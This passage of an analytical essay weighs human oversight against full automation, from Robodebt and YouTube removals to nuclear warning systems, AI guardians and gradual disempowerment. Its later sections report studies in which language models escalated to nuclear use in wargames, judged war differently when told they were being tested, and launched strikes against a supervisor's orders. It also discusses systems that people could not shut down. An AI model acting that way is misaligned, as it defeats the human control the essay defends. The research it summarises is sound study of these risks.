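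Staff now have to review every accusation of fraud, but a lawyer told Bridge Michigan in 2021 that he still heard every day from people with similar problems. His clients aren't a representative sample, but their complaints fit the evidence that human reviewers often miss a machine's errors.

### Removing 11.4 million videos

A wrongly removed video usually does less harm than a false accusation of fraud, but platforms make far more removal decisions. When COVID-19 kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home in 2020, the company could either remove less material or let software remove more without a human check. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose to remove more, knowing that some removals would be mistakes. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

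YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). MyJoyOnline reports that appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so the number of reinstated videos grew from about 41,000 to about 163,000.

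Those reinstatements amount to only 1.4% of removals, but that is the minimum error rate, because nobody appealed against more than 97% of the removals. If a tenth of the other 11 million were also wrong, about 1.1 million harmless videos stayed offline. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the 50% success rate of appeals can't be applied to all removals. To estimate the real error rate, YouTube would have to check a random sample of undisputed removals, as Michigan in effect did with its fraud cases.

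YouTube normally gives a channel a strike for breaking the rules, and enough strikes can close the channel. During this period, it reduced the harm from mistakes by not giving strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. The software could therefore take down a video quickly, but a strike usually required stronger evidence.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has since made notice and appeal a legal duty. Platforms must tell users why they restricted their content and whether they used automation to decide. All but the smallest companies must also give users at least six months to complain, and can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Their transparency reports must include the number of complaints, the number of decisions reversed, and indicators of how accurate their software is. The accuracy indicators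 may be the most useful, because the number of reversals has the same weakness as YouTube's figures from 2020.

### Deleting malware from other people's computers

Automated protection can also act on people's property. In January 2025 the US government announced that the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, hackers working for the Chinese government had used this version of PlugX to control computers and steal information. Most of the owners probably didn't know their computers were infected.

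Computers infected with the PlugX malware regularly contacted a server for instructions, and French police had gained access to that server. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected computer made contact, the FBI and its French partners could request its IP address and, if the computer was in the United States, send the command.

The FBI needed a judge's permission to do this. A federal rule allows one warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more court districts. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* lists what the command would delete: the files that PlugX had created, the settings that started it automatically, and the program and its folder. The warrant didn't allow the FBI to copy the owners' documents. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files. Each warrant was to last 14 days, so the FBI had to justify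 continuing every couple of weeks. It obtained nine warrants in a row between August 2024 and January 2025.

Owners heard about the operation only afterwards. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025 because publicity could have led the hackers to change the malware. It then planned to send copies of the warrant to internet providers, ask them to notify their customers, and publish a notice on its website. A provider might not pass the message on, and a customer might well mistake it for a scam.

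This is weaker notice than anyone should accept for a debt, but there was a good reason for the delay, and few owners would want to keep the malware. It also matters that the action was narrow. PlugX spreads through USB drives, and Sekoia.io, the French security company that found the deletion method, had also developed a way to clean the drives. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, Sekoia itself called that method "highly intrusive", and the FBI apparently used only the simpler command. An infected drive could therefore reinfect a cleaned computer, but the FBI avoided changing people's USB drives.

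Sekoia had seen PlugX infections in more than 170 countries. Because of the legal risks, it let each country's authorities decide whether to clean the infected machines there, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. The wider campaign sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 IP addresses, and judicial authorities were closely involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

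The PlugX warrants would be a poor precedent for patching or shutting down other people's computers, since either could stop a working machine. The affidavit does not provide for compensating owners if something goes wrong. That is tolerable for a tested command that removes only malware, but a government that wanted to patch a hospital's servers should have to decide in advance who would pay for a failure.

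### European law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

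The Conversation's *We need human oversight of machine decisions to stop robo-debt drama* argued in 2019 that Article 22 of the GDPR would have required meaningful human involvement in Robodebt, and that having a person approve the computer's output without reviewing it wouldn't be enough. A European government could still pass a law authorising such a system, but it would have to do so openly and include safeguards. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention income averaging and wrongly stated that no new law was needed.

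The EU's Court of Justice closed a gap in Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score, and SCHUFA declined to give full details. It argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny making a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court didn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on the score, so companies and agencies can still argue that their staff make the real decision.

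Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. A separate article requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

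High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI software that closes valves when it detects contaminated water would probably qualify, but a relay that disconnects customers when the grid reaches a set frequency would not, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also doesn't treat AI used solely for cybersecurity as a safety component. A security agent that isolates a power company's computers could therefore fall outside Article 14 on this ground, even though isolating the wrong computer might interrupt the electricity supply.

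Decisions about public benefits are also on the AI Act's high-risk list, but Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act because it was a fixed rule. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any significant decision about a person made by a machine alone, however simple the calculation.

Article 14 is in force, but providers don't have to comply with it yet. The original deadline for most high-risk uses was August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

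### Who answers for an automated action?

An automated action usually involves a designer who builds the system, an operator who uses it, and a body that authorises it, such as a legislature, a court or a company's board. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the duties among them.

| | Before it starts | While it runs | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Write down the rule and its assumptions, and test it on real cases | Fix faults and tell the operator about them | Give investigators the code and records |
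| Operator | Check that the data is good enough and the staff are trained | Send notice and reasons, decide appeals, and measure errors | Stop the action, reverse it, and find others with the same problem |
| Authorising body | Confirm the lawful basis, decide who must prove what, and set limits and an end date | Have somebody independent audit the system | Compensate people, and change or end the system |

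Dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for the result. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services designed and ran the system, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, relied heavily on what the two departments told him and reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Each party could cite another's assurance, but the question of whether the scheme was lawful remained unanswered.

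Some of those assurances were dishonest. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission found that one former official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and another misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney. It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports.

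Recipients in 2017 needed someone with both the duty and the power to stop the letters. Prosecuting more people might deter dishonesty, but it wouldn't have helped those recipients. The Australian Government later accepted that former ministers bore ultimate responsibility and that the institutions meant to check them had failed.

Responsibility can also fall on someone who has no power to change the decision. In November 2025 Australia made a software tool compulsory for deciding how much home care older people receive. Human assessors collect the information, but they can't override the result, even if it gives less support to someone whose health has got worse. A family may still complain to the assessor, who may be the only person they have met. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that people had asked for 834 internal reviews by mid-2026. The Senate has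 passed a bill that would let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by mid-2026.

#### Reforms after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review. It said agencies should explain in plain language how the process works and publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, and an end to collecting debts still in dispute unless a law expressly allows it.

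Progress has been slow. A review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details of automated decision-making, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). But in November 2026, the Vietnamese news article *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from Tin Tức, reported that the government still had no date for a draft of its wider legal framework. In September, Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require notice, an explanation and a right to review.

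Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. This seems right about appeals in particular. Carney sat on the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, where a person could win a case while the department kept using the same method on thousands of others.

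One remedy would be a circuit breaker for the rule itself. Each week, independent reviewers could check 100 randomly chosen decisions, including ones that nobody had appealed, and five or more mistakes would automatically stop new actions. A sample would reach that limit less than 1% of the time if 1% of all decisions were wrong, and almost always if 20% were. At Robodebt's peak of 20,000 letters a week, this would have meant checking one in 200. The reviewers would have needed payslips or employers' records for each case, but the department's staff already knew how to get them because they had checked about 20,000 files a year that way before Robodebt.

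## The arguments for and against full automation

Some people think machines should act against the worst risks without waiting for permission, because a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to put things right, whereas an agency can refund money it wrongly collected. They argue that people are too slow, make too many mistakes, may not carry out the threats they rely on, and can't watch for danger all the time.

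### Speed

The argument from speed has three premises:

1. Some catastrophes develop faster than people can understand them and agree on a response.
2. A response that waits for a human decision does much less good than an immediate one.
3. A machine can choose a good enough response in the time available.

All three premises hold for deploying airbags and stopping trains in an earthquake, and often for isolating a hacked computer. A nuclear attack satisfies the first, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes.

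The second premise is much weaker for nuclear weapons. Since retaliating can't stop the incoming missiles, a country loses by waiting only if the attack would destroy its ability to retaliate later. The largest nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and could fire hours or days after an attack. Under the threshold rule, the extra harm from delay is therefore small compared with the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Supporters of automation can reply that a surprise attack might kill the leaders or cut their links to the submarines. Deep shelters, named successors and backup radios also reduce that danger, without adding the risk of an automatic launch.

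The third premise requires a trustworthy warning, and warning systems have failed badly.

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | How people recognised the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system | Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing |
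| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Soviet missile launches, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip inserted wrong digits into messages | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors had detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and ground radar later detected nothing |

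In 1979, a false warning of attack led American fighter jets to take off, along with the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. In June 1980, another false warning led bomber crews to start their engines. A machine that launched missiles whenever the display showed an attack would have started a war both times.

A better automated system might not have acted on these false warnings. A rule that required satellites and ground radar to agree would have rejected them all. But radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, roughly halfway through a long flight, so waiting for it would use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

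Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for the radar too, so the popular accounts, which often say that he saved the world, may overstate his role. He later explained that he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Nobody had written that expectation into a rule, although a programmer could have.

Automating one side's response also gives the other side less time to react. If two countries both automate their responses, one system's defensive preparations could trigger the other's before anyone understood what was happening, much as disconnections spread through the Spanish grid. Scharre calls this a "flash war" in *Army of None*.

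#### AI models with a deadline

AI could in principle assess a warning more intelligently than a system that follows a fixed rule. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The roughly 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

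At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. On a scale that ended at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, the median of its most violent moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of those with a deadline. It twice reached all-out war, both times because a simulated accident had worsened an already extreme choice.

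The speed argument for automation is strongest in emergencies that leave very little time, but a model that is restrained in an unhurried test could still be dangerous in those emergencies. However, 21 games are a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three players. The countries were fictional, the players were competing to win, and no human players faced the same scenarios. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

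### Reliability in events that almost never happen

People fall asleep, panic and misread displays, and they often fail to catch a machine's errors when they supervise it. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, keeping people involved could lead to more deaths. This is a good argument for fully automating tasks that come up often, because engineers can count the mistakes that both people and machines make. For a catastrophe that has never happened, somebody would have to show in advance that the machine is more reliable.

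The arithmetic makes this difficult. If a system fails with probability p each time it is needed, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the threshold for the highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one realistic drill a day, this would take 82 years. If the system failed once during testing, they would need about 47,000 trials in total.

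Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied similar reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of such software may aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 computers at once would still take 340 years. They also considered running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs. This reduces the required testing only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing.

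The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real emergency and that the system stays the same. Updating an AI model creates a new system, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again.

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people haven't passed this test either. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without starting a nuclear war by accident. By the same rule, 77 years without such a war show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 4%, assuming each year was equally dangerous. We therefore can't conclude from this record that people are safer than machines. But officers in different places can disagree with one another, whereas every copy of a program will make the same mistake when it receives the same false data.

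#### Simulation and proof

Simulation can provide 30,000 trials in an afternoon and is an excellent way to find faults, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to emergencies like the simulated ones. If the programmers never thought of sunlight reflecting off clouds, even a million simulations without a failure would not show how the system would respond to it.

A formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including ones nobody has tested. It can't show that the specification is right or that the sensors are accurate. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, probably destroyed the spacecraft while following its specification. Proofs are also much harder for learned systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, but each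 network had only 300 artificial neurons. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to write "respond wisely to a nuclear warning" as a mathematical specification.

Proof is more useful for enforcing limits. Engineers could prove that a small, separate program never passes on a launch command without two officers' keys, whatever an AI model recommends.

#### How consistent are AI models?

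Current language models lack the consistency that makes ordinary software attractive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asking each question five times with the answer options in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons on some of the five tries but not others.

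The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, although nuclear use was common in Payne's games. The difference may come largely from the format, because a single question doesn't let a crisis build up over many turns. Jensen and colleagues also point out that their fixed options left out sensible actions such as asking for more information. They had no answers from human experts, so their results can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

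Irrelevant details can also change a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models on the same fictional crisis, varying only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

A model may also behave better when it is obviously being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The probability of winning had been the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with the extra sentence civilian deaths became the most important for 12. The study shows that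 good answers in an obvious safety test are weak evidence of what a model would do in use. It doesn't show that any model was trying to deceive anyone, and the added sentence was unusually direct.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophic escalation in military use. It also describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

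### Credible commitment

A third argument treats the lack of human choice as an advantage:

1. A threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the attacker believes it.
2. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by killing millions of people elsewhere, so an attacker might expect the leader not to retaliate.
3. A machine that retaliates automatically removes this doubt.
4. Automatic retaliation therefore makes an attack less likely.

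The third premise has some support. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But if nobody can cancel a threat, nobody can prevent it from being carried out after a false alarm.

Suppose automatic retaliation cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from one in 500 to one in 1,000. If an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the system is worth having only if it would start one by accident less than once every 1,000 years on average. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of operation without an accidental war.

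Credibility does not always prevent conflict either. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Two copies of Claude considered each other's threats highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also considered each other credible but played all 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was credible because it reliably showed restraint, so what a player is committed to doing seems to matter more than whether its opponent believes it.

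#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something close to an automatic retaliation machine. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was a backup for launching missiles if an American attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on it:

1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would activate the system.
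2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether communications with the military leadership still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain authority to launch.
4. If they used it, special rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

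Hoffman reports that Perimeter's designers considered and rejected a version without the officers. By his account, the system was not fully automated, because some people had to activate it and others had to decide to launch. But the evidence for the officers' role comes mainly from former insiders. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but public sources don't establish how much choice its current crew has.

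Yarynich thought Perimeter made an accidental war less likely. Leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, because they knew somebody could still retaliate if they died. This is a reasonable defence of having a backup, but the backup doesn't need to work without people. Perimeter also did little for deterrence during the Cold War because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

#### Promises to keep people in control

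In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements, all except Israel and North Korea.

The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding and communicating with nuclear forces, not only of the launch decision. The United Nations reports that 118 countries voted for it, nine against, and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that no nuclear-armed state supported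 it.

Some of these governments accept the principle but not the resolution. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which it thought could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

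The resolution isn't legally binding, and even a binding rule would be hard to verify, because a government could remove the need for human approval by changing its software. The promises also don't define control. A president who has six minutes and sees only a machine's summary may formally make the decision while contributing very little to it.

#### Could AI enforce a treaty?

Commitment is more attractive when it helps countries keep an agreement they all want. Two governments might both prefer to limit a dangerous technology but refuse to sign an agreement because each expects the other to cheat. AI inspectors that don't leak secrets, or the automatic enforcement that Forethought suggests, might reassure them. For example, each country could pay a deposit that it would lose automatically if it broke the agreement.

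Deciding whether a country has broken a treaty can be difficult, though. In August 1997, US officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test after instruments detected a small tremor near its Arctic test site. Further analysis indicated that the tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea. An automatic penalty could have punished Russia for an earthquake, and the resulting dispute might have ended the agreement the penalty was meant to protect.

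Forethought also warns that commitment tools could lead to a race to extort. A government might programme a machine to do something terrible unless a rival hands over territory. If the rival believes that nobody can stop the machine, giving in may be its least bad option. Other governments would then have a reason to make their own threats first. If two of them made incompatible demands, both machines might carry out their threats.

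Its other concern is that people could lock in a choice before they are wise enough to make it well. An enforcement system that nobody could amend might still be applying the assumptions of 2030 a century later. Expiry dates and joint amendment would reduce that danger but also weaken the commitment. This trade-off seems worthwhile, because a treaty can work with moderate, refundable penalties, whereas a nuclear threat depends on an irreversible one.

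### Constant vigilance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides the best-known basis for the argument from vigilance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (helpful inventions) or grey (mixed ones), but there may be a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. For instance, if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery, somebody among the world's billions of people would probably have used one.

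If such an invention is possible, stopping nearly every attack may not be enough. Police can't watch everyone, and governments can't reliably act together. Bostrom therefore considers extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. In one scenario, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now and acknowledges that such surveillance could support a tyranny.

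Software that monitors everyone for planned attacks would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and each day the software flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 attackers and about 8 million innocent people a day. A fully automated system would punish or detain everyone it flagged, which is a strong reason to include human reviewers, as Bostrom's scenario does.

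Governments can often watch a few places, such as DNA suppliers and uranium plants, and this is much less intrusive than watching everyone. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone is strongest for an invention with no such bottleneck, but nobody knows whether that kind of invention exists.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, discussed building an "AI nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent disasters and hold back more powerful AI while people learned how to develop it safely. Goertzel proposed giving the nanny strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, and doing things that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would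 also have to hand over control within 200 years.

These restrictions address the right dangers, but they may conflict. Goertzel would also have the AI nanny prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, and a device for switching it off could count as one. There is also no clear way to establish whether most people would oppose a secret action if they knew about it. If the AI nanny makes that judgement itself, the restriction depends on how accurately it predicts people's views.

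### Could anyone stop such a system?

A system able to prevent every catastrophe would have to withstand attempts to shut it down, because anyone planning a catastrophe would have a good reason to disable the system first. It would have to withstand attempts by governments too, since they can also plan catastrophes.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI system prepotent if using it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse that transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. A system could be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way, for example if it copied itself too quickly for people to stop it, or was extremely good at persuading people to give up control.

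A guardian wouldn't have to be prepotent. Designers could try to build one that resists any small group but shuts down if two-thirds of the world's governments agree. It couldn't prevent a catastrophe that those governments caused, but it would still be much better than a prepotent system, because if a prepotent system had a mistaken goal, people couldn't correct it even after everyone had recognised the mistake. Critch and Krueger quote a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people must be very sure of a machine's purpose if they can't interrupt it.

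Critch and Krueger see a role for what they call existential safety systems, which combine people and software to protect the whole world. Three of their four examples only warn people about dangerous manufacturing, new technologies or approaching conflicts, while the fourth helps order dangerous automated systems to shut down. They warn that a system with such broad powers could be misused, and expect strong pressure for many countries to help govern it.

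They also suggest letting any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. This makes it harder for one group to keep a dangerous system running, but also makes needless shutdowns more likely. If each of 20 members had an independent 1% chance of ordering a needless shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The arrangement therefore works only if stopping is safe, and Critch and Krueger point out that it might not be, since one doctor can safely take a day off sick but all of a hospital's doctors can't do so at once.

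#### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control through many small decisions to delegate, without building an unstoppable machine. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose much of that influence. Companies that insist on careful human oversight may lose business to those that don't, and wealthy AI companies could then press governments for rules that speed up the change.

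Each decision to remove a person from an emergency response could be sensible by itself. But after enough of these decisions, a country might have nobody who could run its power grid, question a military warning or investigate the machines' mistakes. It would then be unable to take back control, even though it still had the legal right to do so.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. AI may not replace people in nearly all important work, and governments may keep serving citizens whose labour they no longer need. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, although it already had strong democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become irreversible, but they don't show how likely this is. Their argument is a poor reason to remove sprinklers or grid relays, whose tasks are narrow. It applies much more strongly to systems that set priorities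 or replace the institutions that could correct them.

### Automatic holding actions

Machines can respond quickly without making the final decision. They can take a holding action, such as pausing a DNA order, that stops a situation from getting worse for a limited time while people find out what is happening. The next table lists possible holding actions for some larger risks.

| Warning | Automatic holding action | Cost if the warning is false | What people decide next |
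|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles | Alert leaders to take shelter and switch on backup communications | Disruption and fear, and perhaps alarm in the other country | Whether the attack is real and how to respond |
| A possible breach of a treaty | Freeze the country's deposit | The country gets its money back late | Whether there was a breach and what the penalty should be |
| An AI training run that exceeds an agreed limit | Save the model and pause the run | Some lost computing time | Whether the run may continue |

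A holding action provides some of each benefit claimed for full automation, but not the part that most justifies removing people. It allows a fast first response, but not an irreversible one. It can make the threat of a small penalty credible, and it lets a machine watch all night without the power to punish anyone. Engineers also need less proof of reliability before using it, because a wrong action does less harm.

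AI development may be a good candidate for an automated response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development around the world. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of the current course, and they want governments to use the switch eventually. But even someone who thinks the danger is much smaller might want the ability to stop. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the switch would be difficult to build and wouldn't be a complete strategy. An automatic pause of a few days at a data centre would be far easier to accept than a worldwide halt lasting decades, although it would still need reliable monitoring of the computers.

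Holding actions don't work if the danger keeps growing during the pause. Stopping one computer achieves little if an AI system has already copied itself to others, and holding new DNA orders does nothing about a virus that is already spreading. Some holding actions can also look threatening. If a government shelters its leaders, an enemy might think it is preparing to attack, so governments would have to explain the procedure to one another beforehand. An attacker could also trigger repeated pauses to stall a rival's project.

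Designers must also decide what happens if time runs out before anyone decides. A training run can stay paused, because waiting usually does little harm. A frozen deposit should probably go back to its owner after a fixed period, because otherwise an accusation without evidence could become a permanent penalty. After a missile warning, the system should never treat the lack of a response as permission to launch.
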